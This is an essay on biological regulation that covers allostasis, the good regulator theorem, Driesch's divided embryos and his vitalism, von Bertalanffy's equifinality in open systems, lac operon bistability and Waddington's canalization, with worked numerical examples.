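John Wingfield, who studies wild birds, distinguishes two kinds of overload. The first occurs when an animal needs more energy than it can get. It triggers an emergency response, after which normal life can resume. The second, described in *The Concept of Allostasis* (Wingfield, 2005), occurs when an animal has enough food or too much and also faces social conflict. It does not trigger an escape response, and only learning or a change in social structure relieves it.

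Allostatic load is harder to measure than to define. In 1997, Teresa Seeman and colleagues built an influential index from ten measurements of Americans in their seventies, including blood pressure, cholesterol, waist-to-hip ratio and cortisol. Each person scored a point for every measurement in the riskiest quarter of the group. People with high scores went on to lose more physical and mental function. But several of these measurements are ordinary risk factors for heart disease and would predict decline whether or not the theory is right. The score also depends on who else is in the study, and later researchers have used different measurements and cut-offs. The index is a useful measure of poor health, but weak evidence that sustained adjustment caused the poor health.

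### Does allostasis refute homeostasis?

Sterling argues in *Allostasis* (2012) that the premise of homeostasis is flawed, because regulation serves survival and reproduction rather than constancy. He grants that feedback is everywhere but thinks it can't be the main mechanism, since correcting errors is less efficient than preventing them. Most people with high blood pressure have no identifiable defect in the heart, vessels or kidneys. On his account, their brains have learned to expect constant threat and raise the pressure to match, so drugs that force it down work against a system that isn't broken. He may be right about the cause for some patients, but that wouldn't make the drugs a mistake, and trials have shown that they prevent strokes.

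Bechtel and Bich reply that the argument applies only to the cyberneticists' version of homeostasis, negative feedback to a fixed set point. Bernard and Cannon saw the aim of regulation as keeping the organism able to carry on its activities, which allows its internal conditions to change. A fever of 1 or 2 °C that fights an infection serves that aim, but a rise of 4 or 5 °C does not.

They are right about fixed set points, but their case is weaker on anticipation. They concede that Cannon mentioned the daily swing in temperature without presenting it as an adaptive response, and they can only suggest that he would have welcomed the later research. Allostasis therefore adds something to what Cannon wrote, though nothing that contradicts it. Much of the rest is a dispute about terminology. But if homeostasis is read broadly, as whatever keeps an organism able to function, the concept no longer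 specifies which values the organism will maintain.

### When the target moves

This is a difficulty for any definition that relies on a fixed target set, as Flint's does. But if the target may change, we can take the record of any system and let A(t), the target at time t, contain only the state the system was in at that time. A falling stone would then always be on target, and so would all 288 of the man's blood pressure readings that day, whatever their values.

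One way to test for regulation is to disturb the system and see whether it returns to the path it would otherwise have followed. An animal briefly chilled at noon should be back on its daily temperature curve by evening, while a falling stone pushed sideways lands somewhere else. But a mug of coffee also passes this test, even though it doesn't regulate its temperature. In a house that warms by day and cools by night, a mug that is briefly heated or chilled will drift back to the temperature of the house.

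The physiologist Christopher Gordon calls a change in a variable "forced" if the body's responses oppose it and "regulated" if they promote it. This test handles the coffee example because coffee has no responses. But it assumes that the body's responses all act in the same direction, and they don't always. In 1973, experimenters warmed either the spinal cord or the hypothalamus and cooled the other, and the animals showed heating and cooling responses at the same time. Gordon's test gives no clear answer in that case.

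The target can also depend on context, by a rule stated in advance. If x is the regulated variable, c the context (asleep, infected, hibernating) and A(c) the target range in that context, the set of all pairs (x, c) with x in A(c) is fixed again. The rule has to be much shorter than the record and has to predict new cases. A list of 288 targets explains nothing, but one pressure range for each of five activities, tested on the following day, could easily prove wrong. Bechtel and Bich instead fix the goal, which is whatever keeps the organism able to function. Their criterion rules out a fever 5 °C above normal, but it doesn't predict whether blood pressure at noon will be 110/70 or 80/50, since both are compatible with life.

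Combining the context rule with the disturbance test and Gordon's test seems the best of these options, because it keeps the target set fixed and makes the claim refutable. Someone still has to choose which contexts count, as well as which variables to track.

### Whether a regulator needs a model

A controller that anticipates seems to need some representation of what is coming. Sennesh, Theriault, Brooks and colleagues hold in *Interoception as modeling, allostasis as control* (2022) that allostasis requires a model of the changing conditions inside the body. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby offered what looks like a general proof in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (1970).

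In their set-up, a system is in some state s, a regulator produces a response r, and the outcome depends on both. The best regulator is the one that makes the outcome vary least, as measured by its entropy. Suppose the state s is the weather, which can be −1, 0 or +1, the response is one of the same three numbers, and the outcome is the sum of the two. If the regulator always produces r = −s, the outcome is 0 every time, so the outcome's entropy is zero.

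Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator gives exactly one response to each state of the system. A regulator that produced different outcomes in the same state could lower the entropy of outcomes by always choosing the one that is already more common overall. Switching between responses that lead to the same outcome adds needless complexity.

The "model" is therefore only a rule that assigns a response to each state. A rule that gives the same response to every state counts as a model if it works best. The theorem assumes that the regulator has access to the system's state, so it shows nothing about memory, inference or prediction. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee good regulation, because a regulator that always held an animal at 45 °C would score as well as one that held it at 37 °C.

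Control theory has a stricter result, the internal model principle of Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham (1976). Roughly, a linear controller that cancels a class of disturbances exactly, even when its constants are slightly off, must contain a copy of the process that generates them. The toy body's single integrator can reproduce the effect of a constant wind and so cancel it, but cancelling a steadily strengthening wind would take a second integrator.

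In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl, Manuel Baltieri and colleagues (2025) prove that whenever a system succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about its surroundings that it updates with sensory input. A belief here is a set of possibilities, so an observer can interpret the state of a bacterium in lactose, for example, as ruling out some surroundings and allowing others.

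The theorem covers systems that seem to have no model, because the belief may be trivial. A system that succeeds whatever happens can be interpreted as believing that anything might be the case. Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer supplies the interpretation, so the theorem can't show that an animal's brain contains a model in any richer sense. Showing that requires experiments like the one with the rats, which warmed up when they got the cue without the alcohol.

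## Driesch's divided embryos and the argument for vitalism

A rat that warms itself after a dose of alcohol returns to its earlier temperature, but an embryo develops towards a form it has never had. The early embryos of some animals reach that form even if an experimenter removes half their cells. The German zoologist Hans Driesch discovered this in sea urchins in 1891. By 1899 he had decided that no physical mechanism could explain it and that living things must contain a further factor, outside physics and chemistry. Philosophers call this view vitalism. His experiments have held up well, so anyone who rejects his conclusion has to find the mistake in his argument.

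### Roux's half and Driesch's whole

In lectures reproduced in Gifford Archives' *The Foundations of the Physiology of Development*, Driesch recalls that he set out to confirm August Weismann's theory of development. Weismann had proposed that the nucleus of a fertilized egg contains an invisible structure whose parts correspond to the parts of the animal. Each cell division would split this structure, the first perhaps separating right from left and the second upper from lower, until every cell held only the piece that fixed its own fate.

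Wilhelm Roux, who held a similar theory, tested it on frog eggs in 1888. According to Kearl's *Contributions to the Development of the Embryo*, he began by pricking one of the first two cells with a cold needle, and the eggs either failed to develop or developed normally. On the third day he heated the needle and held it in place longer. This destroyed most of the eggs, but in a small share one cell died and the other kept dividing.

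The surviving cell produced half an embryo. Jenkinson's *Experimental Embryology* (1909) describes half a neural tube, mesoderm (the layer that gives rise to muscle) on one side only, and half a gut, open towards the dead cell. The notochord, a rod that forms before the backbone, was whole, and Roux attributed this to early regeneration.

Driesch expected the same result from sea urchins. Kearl's *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development* reports that Driesch put about a hundred two-cell embryos in a small glass container and shook it hard for five minutes, which separated about ten cells each time. He collected about fifty isolated cells, and thirty survived the first divisions. At first they developed as Roux would have predicted. By the time a whole embryo would have had sixteen cells, each isolated cell had become eight, which had the sizes and arrangement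 of half an embryo and formed a hemisphere.

On the first evening the rim of the hemisphere began to bend inwards. By morning the hemisphere had become a small but complete blastula, a hollow ball of cells. Driesch still expected half a gut the next day, but he found a whole gastrula, the stage at which the gut forms, and then a whole swimming larva, normal except for its size. He later raised a whole larva from one of the first four cells, and another from three of the four together.

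He also squeezed eggs between glass plates. Sea urchin embryos normally have two rings of four cells at the eight-cell stage, but under the plates all eight cells lay in one flat sheet. When Driesch released the pressure, the next division produced two sheets of eight. Almost every nucleus now had different neighbours, so if each had carried a fixed piece of the plan, the organs should have ended up in the wrong places, but the larvae were normal. He also fused two embryos at the blastula stage and raised one giant animal from them.

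Frog embryos turned out to be more like sea urchin embryos than they first seemed. The American zoologist Thomas Hunt Morgan repeated Roux's experiment and found that the surviving cell made half an embryo if the egg's dark pole stayed on top, but a whole embryo of half the size if the white pole was on top, probably because the heavy yolk sank and the cell's contents rearranged. In 1910 Jesse McClendon separated the frog's first two cells without killing either, and he too obtained whole embryos. Kearl concludes that killing the cell made the difference. But Morgan got whole embryos with the dead cell still attached, which suggests that the outcome depended on whether the surviving cell's contents could rearrange.

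### Fate as a function of position

Driesch distinguished what a cell normally becomes, its prospective value, from everything it could become, its prospective potency. In the young sea urchin embryo, each cell could become much more than it normally does. Driesch called a group of such cells a harmonious equipotential system. It is equipotential because any cell can form any part, and harmonious because the parts fit together in the right proportions however many cells remain. He compared it to a hundred workmen building a bridge, where the rest must finish the work if some fall ill.

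He summed up his results in a formula:

p.v.(X) = f(s, l, E)

The prospective value of a cell X depends on the size s of the piece it is in, its location l relative to the edges of that piece, and a factor E that is the same in every experiment. Suppose an animal is a row of 90 cells, in which the first third becomes head, the middle third trunk and the last third tail. Cell 40 normally becomes trunk. Removing cells 46 to 90 leaves cell 40 near the end of a row of 45, so it becomes tail. Removing cells 1 to 30 instead makes it the tenth cell in a row of 60, so it becomes head. Here E would be the rule "head, trunk, tail, in equal thirds".

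The argument for vitalism concerns what E is. In 1894 Driesch still explained E mechanically, and Churchill reconstructs his explanation in *From Machine-Theory to Entelechy*. On this account, every nucleus keeps the full hereditary material, and the surrounding cytoplasm determines which chemical signals can reach it. The nucleus responds by releasing substances that change the cytoplasm, which makes the cell sensitive to new signals. In outline, this is very close to the modern view.

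Driesch abandoned this theory because divided embryos kept their proportions. When he cut a gastrula in two, the gut of each small larva still divided into the usual three regions, in the usual ratio. Suppose a region begins where some influence from one end of the embryo has faded to a certain strength. In a piece half as long, the influence should fade over the same distance, so the region should begin much too far along. Jenkinson explains that the distance over which these forces act would have to change to suit the size of every fragment. Driesch thought nothing material could make this happen.

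### The argument step by step

In its short form, the argument has two premises and two conclusions.

1. A machine cut in two does not give two whole machines.
2. An embryo cut in two gives two whole embryos.
3. So an embryo is not a machine.
4. So something that is not physical directs its development.

In a more careful version of the argument, Driesch defined a machine as any specific arrangement of physical and chemical parts that produces a specific effect, so a cell's chemistry would count. He argued that such an arrangement cannot stay the same if someone removes or rearranges its parts. In the row of 90 cells, cells 1 to 60 can make a whole animal, and so can cells 2 to 61, 3 to 62 and so on. If a machine built the animal, each of these stretches would have to contain the complete machine, and cell 40 would have to be a different part of it in each stretch, which Driesch called absurd.

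The first conclusion follows if both premises hold without exception. The second also assumes that Driesch had considered every possible physical explanation. He said openly that his proof worked by exclusion, and he had ruled out outside stimuli, the breakdown of a complex chemical and an internal machine.

### Embryos that do not recover

The second premise is true only of some cuts. A sea urchin egg has an axis running from its animal pole to its vegetal pole, where the gut will begin. The first two divisions both pass through this axis, so each of the first four cells gets both animal and vegetal material. The third division runs across the axis, separating animal from vegetal material. Driesch at first claimed only that the blastula's cells were equivalent "at least around the axis". By the time he reached the machine argument, he was using a diagram, included in the Gifford Archives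 text, to claim wholeness for every imaginable volume, whatever its size.

The Swedish embryologist Sven Hörstadius became known for dividing eggs at the equator instead. *Nuclearization of β-catenin in ectodermal precursors confers organizer-like ability to induce endomesoderm* summarizes the classical experiment, in which an unfertilized egg is split this way and both halves are then fertilized. The vegetal half gives an almost normal embryo. The animal half becomes a hollow ball covered in cilia, with no gut or mouth. Driesch had seen something similar when the animal halves of his late blastulae healed but developed no further.

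Sea stars show the same limit. *Lineage tracing shows that cell size asymmetries predict the dorsoventral axis* reports that every cell could form a larva at the two-cell and four-cell stages. At the eight-cell stage only the four vegetal cells could, and they were slow to establish which side was the back.

Hörstadius also cut unfertilized eggs along the axis from pole to pole and found that the halves often developed as a left and right pair or a back and belly pair. He concluded that the egg already has a back and a belly. *The Maternal Maverick/GDF15-like TGF-β Ligand Panda Directs Dorsal-Ventral Axis Formation* supports this conclusion, reporting that a gene product the mother puts into the egg orients the back-to-belly axis by being more active on one side than the other. Driesch's quartered embryos must be able to re-establish this axis after losing part of the pattern, though they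 cannot re-establish the one from pole to pole.

The size of the piece matters as well as direction. In amphioxus, a small fishlike relative of the vertebrates, a single cell from the two-cell stage develops into a whole embryo, and one from the four-cell stage sometimes does. A cell from the eight-cell stage usually forms an open plate of cells that swims but never develops a gut, and one from the sixteen-cell stage forms an irregular heap. Jenkinson left open whether the smaller pieces lack a specific substance or just don't have enough material.

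Some embryos hardly recover from losing cells or cytoplasm. A single cell from a two-cell comb jelly embryo develops into roughly half an animal. Driesch and Morgan produced the same defects by cutting cytoplasm from one side of an undivided comb jelly egg while leaving its nucleus intact. In a mollusc, Henry Crampton removed a lobe of cytoplasm that contained no nucleus, and the larvae lacked one type of tissue, the mesenchyme. Even fairly close relatives can differ in how well they recover, as amphioxus embryos do so well and sea squirt embryos do not.

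So an embryo's basin of attraction is limited, and how far it extends depends on the direction of the disturbance. This refutes the strong version of the argument, in which all cells are interchangeable. It doesn't refute the short version, because a quarter of a sea urchin embryo still becomes a whole larva, whereas a quarter of a clock doesn't become a whole clock.

### Mechanisms that survive division

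The first premise is true of clocks but not of every physical arrangement. Half a bar magnet is a whole magnet with two poles. Driesch knew this, and in 1893 he had compared the smallest parts of the egg to tiny magnets, all pointing the same way. When he later considered a machine that was the same in all its parts, he called it "a very strange sort of machine" and gave no further reason why it couldn't exist.

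Jenkinson replied in 1909 that development can begin from a fairly simple structure, which may well divide into pieces that each contain all its parts in the right proportions. Muller (1996), in *From the Aristotelian soul to genetic and epigenetic information*, gives the reply that lecturers now offer their students, that every cell carries the complete genetic information. The German embryologist Hans Spemann had already found evidence for this. He tied a hair around a fertilized newt egg so that one side had no nucleus. When the other side had reached eight or sixteen cells, a nucleus slipped across the bridge between them, and both sides became complete embryos. On Weismann's theory, that nucleus should have held only an eighth or a sixteenth of the plan.

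A complete copy of the instructions in every cell only partly answers Driesch's argument, because something else must make one cell form gut and another skin. Even with a full set of drawings each, his workmen could finish the bridge only if they found out which parts were still missing.

In the late 1960s the British biologist Lewis Wolpert proposed that cells get this from what he called positional information. Suppose one end of the row of 90 cells keeps some chemical at a concentration of 1, the other end keeps it at 0, and the concentration falls in a straight line between them. Every cell becomes head if its concentration is above 2/3, tail if it is below 1/3, and trunk if it is in between. Cell 40 has a concentration of about 0.56 and becomes trunk. If someone removes cells 46 to 90 and the concentration at the new end drops to 0, the gradient becomes steeper. Cell 40 now has a concentration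 of about 0.11 and becomes tail, as Driesch's formula requires.

This answers the charge of absurdity. Cell 40 can belong to many different wholes because it contains the same rule in all of them, and only the concentration differs. The model also explains failures, since a piece that cannot restore its missing end will have no proper gradient. This may be what happens in the animal half of a sea urchin egg.

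Muller notes that Wolpert's vocabulary is close to Driesch's, with "positional value" in place of "prospective value". But Wolpert always meant a physical quantity that biologists could look for. The first convincing example of such a quantity came from fruit flies. In the 1980s, Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and her colleagues showed that the protein Bicoid forms a gradient in the egg and controls which genes are active along it.

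### Signals that fit the size of the embryo

The straight-line gradient adjusts to the length of the row only because both ends are held at fixed values. Many signals instead spread from one end and break down on the way. Their concentration is then roughly e^(−x/λ), where x is the distance from the source and λ measures the signal's reach. If λ is fixed, cells change fate at fixed distances from the source, and a small embryo gets a truncated pattern. *Scale invariance of BMP signaling gradients in zebrafish* likewise notes that the physical processes thought to form patterns do not adjust to size by themselves. Driesch's objection about working distances was therefore a good one, but he was wrong to think that it had no material solution.

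If an experimenter halves an early frog embryo and keeps the dorsal half, from which the back would have formed, it can become a small tadpole with normal proportions. The signal involved is a protein called BMP, which is more active towards the belly. *ADMP controls the size of Spemann's organizer* describes how a group of cells on the dorsal side, the organizer, releases a second protein, Chordin, which blocks BMP and also carries it towards the belly. An enzyme called Tolloid breaks Chordin down, and Sizzled, a protein produced on the belly side, inhibits Tolloid. According to *Diversity and robustness of bone morphogenetic protein pattern formation*, the pattern fits the size of a frog embryo only if Sizzled controls the breakdown of Chordin in this way.

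A simplified calculation shows why this might work. Suppose the concentration of Chordin at distance x from the organizer is e^(−x/λ), where λ increases with the amount of Sizzled because Sizzled protects Chordin. Suppose also that cells at the far end, at distance L, make Sizzled until the Chordin there reaches 0.01, and that Sizzled does not break down. The system can settle only when e^(−L/λ) = 0.01, so λ = L/4.6. If cells change fate where Chordin is 0.1, they do so at 2.3λ, which is half of L.

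| Length of embryo | Boundary with feedback | Boundary with λ fixed at 217 µm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 µm | 500 µm | 500 µm |
| 500 µm | 250 µm | 500 µm |

The feedback keeps the boundary in the middle of the smaller embryo, which would otherwise end exactly where its belly should begin. The amount of Sizzled is a running total that stops growing only when the far end has the right concentration, so this is integral control, the kind that lets *E. coli* adapt exactly. Naama Barkai, who helped explain the bacterium's adaptation, also worked on the fruit fly's version of this system. *Embryonic scaling* reports that she and her colleagues showed that its gradient is robust to changes in the dose of the genes involved.

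The adjustment has limits. In zebrafish, the gradient still fits embryos that researchers have made up to 30% smaller, but that is a much smaller reduction than halving. The ventral half of a frog embryo, which lacks the organizer, does not become a tadpole. Spemann found the same in newts and called the result a belly piece. It has all three germ layers, the basic layers of an embryo, but none of the structures of the back.

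None of this explains in detail how Driesch's own embryos developed. *Unraveling the regulative development and molecular mechanisms of identical sea urchin twins* reports that the molecular mechanisms remain poorly understood more than a century after his experiments. But Driesch claimed that no physical arrangement could do what his embryos did, and one working example is enough to refute that claim.

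### What entelechy explains

*The Science and Philosophy of the Organism* (Driesch, 1908) traces Driesch's proof of vitalism to a book published in 1899. Driesch named his factor E "entelechy", borrowing Aristotle's word for something that has its end within itself. He insisted that entelechy acted on things in space by holding back some of the chemically possible reactions, although it had no location in space and was neither a force nor a form of energy.

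Muller compares this with the demon that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined, which creates order without using energy by sorting fast molecules from slow ones. A real sorter would need energy to tell the molecules apart. Driesch thought that organisms actually do what the demon does, and he seems not to have persuaded any leading physicist.

Jenkinson made the simpler objection that a factor that knows what form to produce must be at least as complex as that form, and so needs explaining just as much. He called entelechy "a photograph of the problem", a phrase Driesch had used against Weismann and Roux.

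The logical empiricists, philosophers of the early and mid twentieth century who wanted scientific claims to have testable consequences, objected that entelechy yields no predictions. Carl Hempel pointed out that a scientific theory can refer to something invisible, as the theory of gravity does with gravitational fields. But that theory includes laws for the strength and direction of the pull, whereas Driesch gave no law for when entelechy acts or what it will do.

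Driesch might have answered that his formula predicts where the parts of a small larva will form, and he was right about many cases. But he adds that one must first know the animal's normal proportions, which come from observing normal animals. Replacing the word "entelechy" with "unknown mechanism" would not change the predictions. Entelechy also does not explain why a vegetal half succeeds and an animal half fails. Driesch could say that entelechy lacked the right materials in the animal half, but then the materials would explain the difference.

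The gradient model does better here because it makes risky predictions. If Sizzled lets the pattern fit the embryo, an embryo without Sizzled should lose that ability, and the frog experiments support this.

Driesch also studied *Tubularia*, a small flower-like polyp that can regrow its head. When he removed part of a regrowing head, different animals completed it by different routes. He called this equifinality, and it seemed to support vitalism. Ludwig von Bertalanffy later argued that equifinality does not require an entelechy, because physical systems that exchange matter with their surroundings can also reach the same end by different routes.

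## Equifinality in open systems

The Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy thought the vitalists asked the important questions but gave unscientific answers (Drack 2015, *Ludwig von Bertalanffy's Organismic View on the Theory of Evolution*). In an early definition, he described an organism as a system that "stays, even when disturbed from outside, in its own state", or builds that state up. This is similar to Flint's definition of an optimizing system.

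Von Bertalanffy's case for equifinality without vitalism depends on the difference between open and closed systems. *General System Theory* (von Bertalanffy, 1968), a collection that includes his 1940 paper on the subject, defines an open system as one that exchanges matter with its surroundings and a closed system as one that is cut off from them. (Physicists now usually call the second kind an isolated system, and use "closed" for one that exchanges energy but not matter.) A living body is an open system. He estimated that the human body replaces its proteins in not much more than a hundred days, yet the amount of protein stays about the same. He called this condition a steady state and distinguished it from chemical equilibrium, which a sealed flask reaches and in which a system can do no work.

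Bertalanffy called a quantity equifinal if the starting conditions can change without changing its final value. He claimed that an open system that reaches a steady state reaches the same one from any starting conditions, and that a closed system cannot be equifinal in all its quantities.

### An open cell and a sealed flask

Suppose a substance flows into a cell at a constant rate k₁, and in each unit of time the cell removes a fixed proportion k₂ of whatever it contains. The amount x changes according to dx/dt = k₁ − k₂x, and the solution is

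x(t) = k₁/k₂ + (x₀ − k₁/k₂)e^(−k₂t)

The starting amount x₀ appears only in the second term, which shrinks to zero. With k₁ = 10 and k₂ = 0.5, the level settles at 20. A cell that starts with 0 has 12.6 after two units of time and 19.9 after ten. A cell that starts with 100 has 49.4 after two units and 20.5 after ten. The level falls when a cell holds more than 20 because it loses more than it takes in, and it rises from zero because an empty cell has nothing to lose.

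If the inflow doubles, the level moves to 40. So equifinality covers only one half of homeostasis: it explains how a level returns after a disturbance, but not how it stays the same when conditions change. Halving k₂ also moves the level to 40, so a cell can change its steady state by making more or less of the enzyme that removes the substance. In a sealed flask, by contrast, von Bertalanffy pointed out that a catalyst only changes how soon the reaction reaches equilibrium.

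A sealed flask contains two substances, A and B, which turn into each other with equal rate constants. The flask ends with 5 units of each whether it starts with 10 of A and no B or with 3 of A and 7 of B. If it starts with 100 units in total, it ends with 50 of each.

This agrees with his second claim, because the total never changes, so a different starting total must give a different end state. But the flask's end state doesn't depend on how the total was first divided, which contradicts a broader statement in the same book that changing the initial conditions of a closed system will change its final state.

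### The reply to Driesch

Driesch inferred that embryos break the laws of physics from the fact that a half embryo and a whole one reach the same form. Von Bertalanffy replied that open systems also reach the same final state from different starting conditions whenever they attain a steady state, so no law is broken. The example of the cell with constant inflow is enough to show this.

It explains much less about embryos. The equation gives the amount of a substance, whereas Driesch wanted to know how the parts of an animal end up in the right places. According to Drack, von Bertalanffy himself held that one cannot derive a three-dimensional form from quantities such as concentrations alone.

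The half embryos also fit the theory less well than von Bertalanffy suggested. They became larvae of normal proportions but smaller than usual, so at that stage they were equifinal in proportions but not in size. The sealed flask likewise keeps its total and restores its ratio. The similarity may arise because sea urchin embryos breathe but don't feed until they are larvae, so they have little new material to grow with. Feeding can presumably remove the size difference later, as it does in human identical twins, whom he also cited.

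Bertalanffy attributed some embryos' failure to recover from damage to what he called progressive mechanization. He thought that every part of an embryo at first interacts with every other, but that the parts become independent as development proceeds, so losing one then leaves a permanent gap. This fits the amphioxus embryo, whose isolated cells can form less of the body after each division, but it doesn't predict when the change will happen or explain why a sea urchin egg recovers from a cut in one direction and not in another.

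### Open systems with two steady states

von Bertalanffy derived his first claim for equations whose terms are linear, like those above. He wrote that a general proof was difficult, and that some open systems grow without limit or oscillate. He also set aside systems whose behaviour depends on their past, which he thought would need a different kind of equation. But an ordinary equation will do if it has two steady states.

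Suppose the cell's inflow is 10 when x is above 10 and 1 otherwise, while removal is still 0.5x. A cell that starts with 9 takes in 1 and loses 4.5, so it declines to 2. A cell that starts with 11 takes in 10 and loses 5.5, so it rises to 20. Both cells are open and reach a steady state, but which one they reach depends on how much they start with.

The lac operon of *E. coli*, a group of neighbouring genes for taking up and digesting lactose, is a real example. One of the genes makes permease, a protein that brings lactose into the cell. Biologists often replace lactose with TMG, a similar molecule that the cell takes up but cannot digest. TMG inside the cell switches the genes on, so the cell makes more permease, which brings in more TMG.

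Novick and Weiner (1957), in *Enzyme Induction as an All-or-None Phenomenon*, introduced the maintenance concentration. *Transcriptional Infidelity Promotes Heritable Phenotypic Change in a Bistable Gene Network* explains that at this concentration of TMG, cells that already have permease collect enough TMG to stay on, while cells without permease cannot and stay off. Two years later, Melvin Cohn and Kazutoshi Horibata gave TMG and glucose to bacteria growing on succinate. When they added both at once, the cells made almost none of the enzyme that digests lactose. When they added the TMG some 15 minutes earlier, the cells kept making the enzyme for up to 130 generations. Narang and Pilyugin (2007), in *Bistability of the lac operon during growth of Escherichia coli on lactose*, report that this difference disappeared in mutants without permease, as expected if permease sustains the "on" state.

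Ozbudak, Thattai and colleagues (2004), in *Multistability in the lactose utilization network of Escherichia coli*, measured the effect in single cells. They inserted a gene for a green fluorescent protein under the same control as the lac genes, so that cells glowed when the operon was on. They started some populations fully on and others fully off, then grew them for 20 hours at various concentrations of TMG. All the cells ended up off below 3 micromolar and on above 30. Between those concentrations, the outcome depended on whether the cells had started on or off. At 18 micromolar, some initially off cells switched on by chance and glowed more than a hundred times as brightly as the rest.

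The next part of the experiment is the most relevant to von Bertalanffy's claim. A repressor protein normally keeps the lac genes off. The researchers gave the bacteria extra pieces of DNA that bound the repressor, leaving less of it to act on the genes. In normal cells, full activity is about 170 times the repressed level. Their mathematical model predicted that the dependence on history would vanish when this ratio dropped below 9. Cells with a ratio of 50 still switched abruptly, but in cells with a ratio of 5, activity rose smoothly with TMG concentration. Both kinds of cell were equally open to their surroundings, but they differed in whether the equations had one stable steady state or two.

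It is less clear how much this matters to bacteria outside the laboratory. Ozbudak and colleagues found no split into on and off cells when the food was lactose, though Narang and Pilyugin note that Ozbudak's group reported testing only cells that were off at the start. Narang and Pilyugin argue that two steady states are nearly impossible on lactose, because cells with more permease grow faster and growth dilutes the permease.

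The number of steady states also explains how the sealed flask behaves. The flask has one steady state for each possible total amount, so its final state depends on the total but not on how that total was divided at the start. The cell with constant inflow has only one steady state, which it reaches from any starting point.

### Interrupted growth

von Bertalanffy's own example of equifinality in a whole animal was the growth of rats. A vitamin deficiency stopped the rats' growth on the 50th day. When they got a normal diet again, they started growing and reached the normal final weight, but later than other rats.

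He explained this by assuming that an animal builds tissue in proportion to the surface through which it absorbs food, and breaks tissue down in proportion to its weight w. If the surface grows as w^(2/3), then

dw/dt = ηw^(2/3) − κw

where η and κ are constants for the species. Writing L for the cube root of w turns this into dL/dt = η/3 − (κ/3)L, which is the equation for the cell with constant inflow. The final weight is (η/κ)³, whatever the starting weight. Nothing in the animal needs to store this number or compare its present weight with it.

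The equation also predicts that a rat that resumes growing at a given weight should grow exactly as fast as a younger rat of that weight, so it should follow the normal curve with a delay. In 1963 Andrea Prader, James Tanner and Gustav-Adolf von Harnack introduced the term "catch-up growth" for the growth of children who, after an illness or starvation ended, grew unusually fast for their age and often returned to the curve they had been following. The equation cannot produce catch-up growth if η and κ stay the same.

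Recovery also depends on when the animal is underfed. In the same year, Elsie Widdowson and Robert McCance reported that rats underfed in the first weeks of life stayed small even when they later had plenty of food, while rats underfed when older mostly recovered. The rats in von Bertalanffy's example were already seven weeks old. His equation could account for the rats that stayed small if early hunger permanently lowers η. A 10% fall in η would make the adult about 27% lighter, because final weight depends on the cube of η.

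In 1994, Jeffrey Baron and colleagues slowed the growth of one leg bone in young rabbits by infusing a steroid into its growth plate, the layer of cartilage where a bone lengthens. After the infusion stopped, that growth plate grew faster than the one in the other leg. A signal that reached both legs equally probably would not have had this effect, which suggests that at least part of catch-up growth is local and doesn't require the brain to compare the body's size with a target.

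### The organism and its sealed surroundings

Flint's example is a tree in a sealed block of space with its soil and air. By von Bertalanffy's definitions, the tree is an open system and the block is closed, so Flint and von Bertalanffy seem to disagree about whether the example can be equifinal.

A cell can be equifinal even if the closed system that contains it isn't. For example, the cell with constant inflow could be in a sealed room with a store of 10,000 units of its substance, which supplies the cell with 10 units per unit of time. In one such room the cell starts with 0 units, and in another it starts with 100. At time 500, both cells contain 20 units, but the second room contains 100 more units of waste. The store runs out at time 1,000, and the steady state then ends as the level in the cell falls towards zero.

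Flint's target set is "the block contains a full-grown tree", which does not specify how much carbon dioxide or dead leaf is in the rest of the block. Blocks that start with different amounts of carbon can all reach this set, although they never become identical. Von Bertalanffy's theorem rules out only closed systems in which every quantity is equifinal, and Flint does not need every quantity to be equifinal.

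### General system theory and its critics

Equifinality was one of the main examples in general system theory, a discipline that von Bertalanffy proposed in the 1940s to state principles that hold for systems of any kind. For instance, the same exponential law describes money earning interest and bacteria multiplying.

*On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"* (Drack and Pouvreau, 2015) describes how Bertalanffy separated his systemology from cybernetics, which started from feedback and machines. He thought regulation came first from the interplay of processes in an open system, and that feedback was a secondary kind that depends on fixed structures such as sense organs and nerves. The difference is smaller than he made it sound. In the cell with constant inflow, a rise in the level increases the rate of removal, which lowers the level. Many engineers would call that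 negative feedback, even though it has no sensor.

The main criticism is that such a general theory explains very little. The economist Kenneth Boulding, who supported von Bertalanffy, warned in 1956 that a theory loses content as it becomes more general. Von Bertalanffy himself illustrated the objection with equifinality, admitting that nobody could say in detail how an egg becomes an animal. He replied that the theory offered what the economist Friedrich Hayek called "explanation in principle". Economists, he wrote, can explain how markets work but can't predict the price of a particular share.

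The reply is enough to answer Driesch, who had said that even an explanation in principle was impossible, but it is weaker as a defence of the general theory. Von Bertalanffy expected an explanation in principle to become a full theory once someone supplied the right numbers, but whether the lac operon is equifinal at all depends on those numbers.

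## Canalization and the buffering of development

In von Bertalanffy's growth equation, a small change in one constant makes a much larger change in adult weight. Much of an animal's anatomy seems less sensitive. Wild fruit flies of one species differ at many places in their DNA, and their pupae live through hot afternoons and cold nights, yet nearly all develop the same veins in the same places on their wings.

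The British embryologist Conrad Waddington called this canalization. He argued in *Canalization of Development and the Inheritance of Acquired Characters* (1942) that natural selection favours it, because an organism usually does best when a developmental response reaches its optimal value regardless of the strength of the stimulus. In *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (1953), he described canalized development as buffered, so that it reaches roughly the best end result despite minor variations in genes or environment. He added in a 1956 textbook that a mass of tissue in a normal fly becomes either a leg or a wing, and is hard to turn into something in between.

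### A path instead of a value

A chilled mammal warms up again to about 37 °C. An embryo's normal state changes from hour to hour, so an embryo that recovers from chilling rejoins the course it would have followed, at a later point. In 1957 Waddington proposed the word "homeorhesis" for this, replacing the Greek for "standing" in "homeostasis" with the Greek for "flow". An animal that returns to its daily temperature curve after a chill does much the same.

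Genetic differences need another test. A mutation present in the fertilized egg changes the rule f the embryo follows from the start, so it never had an undisturbed path to rejoin. Researchers can only compare embryos with and without the mutation and see how much the outcomes differ.

To show that development is buffered against a disturbance, one has to expose two kinds of organism to it and find that one changes less. If a mutation changes the length of a wing vein by 1% in one strain of fly and by 10% in another, the first strain is more canalized, at least with respect to that mutation. The 1% change alone would not show buffering, because the gene may have little to do with veins. Nor is it enough that all the flies in a bottle look alike, because they may simply have the same genes.

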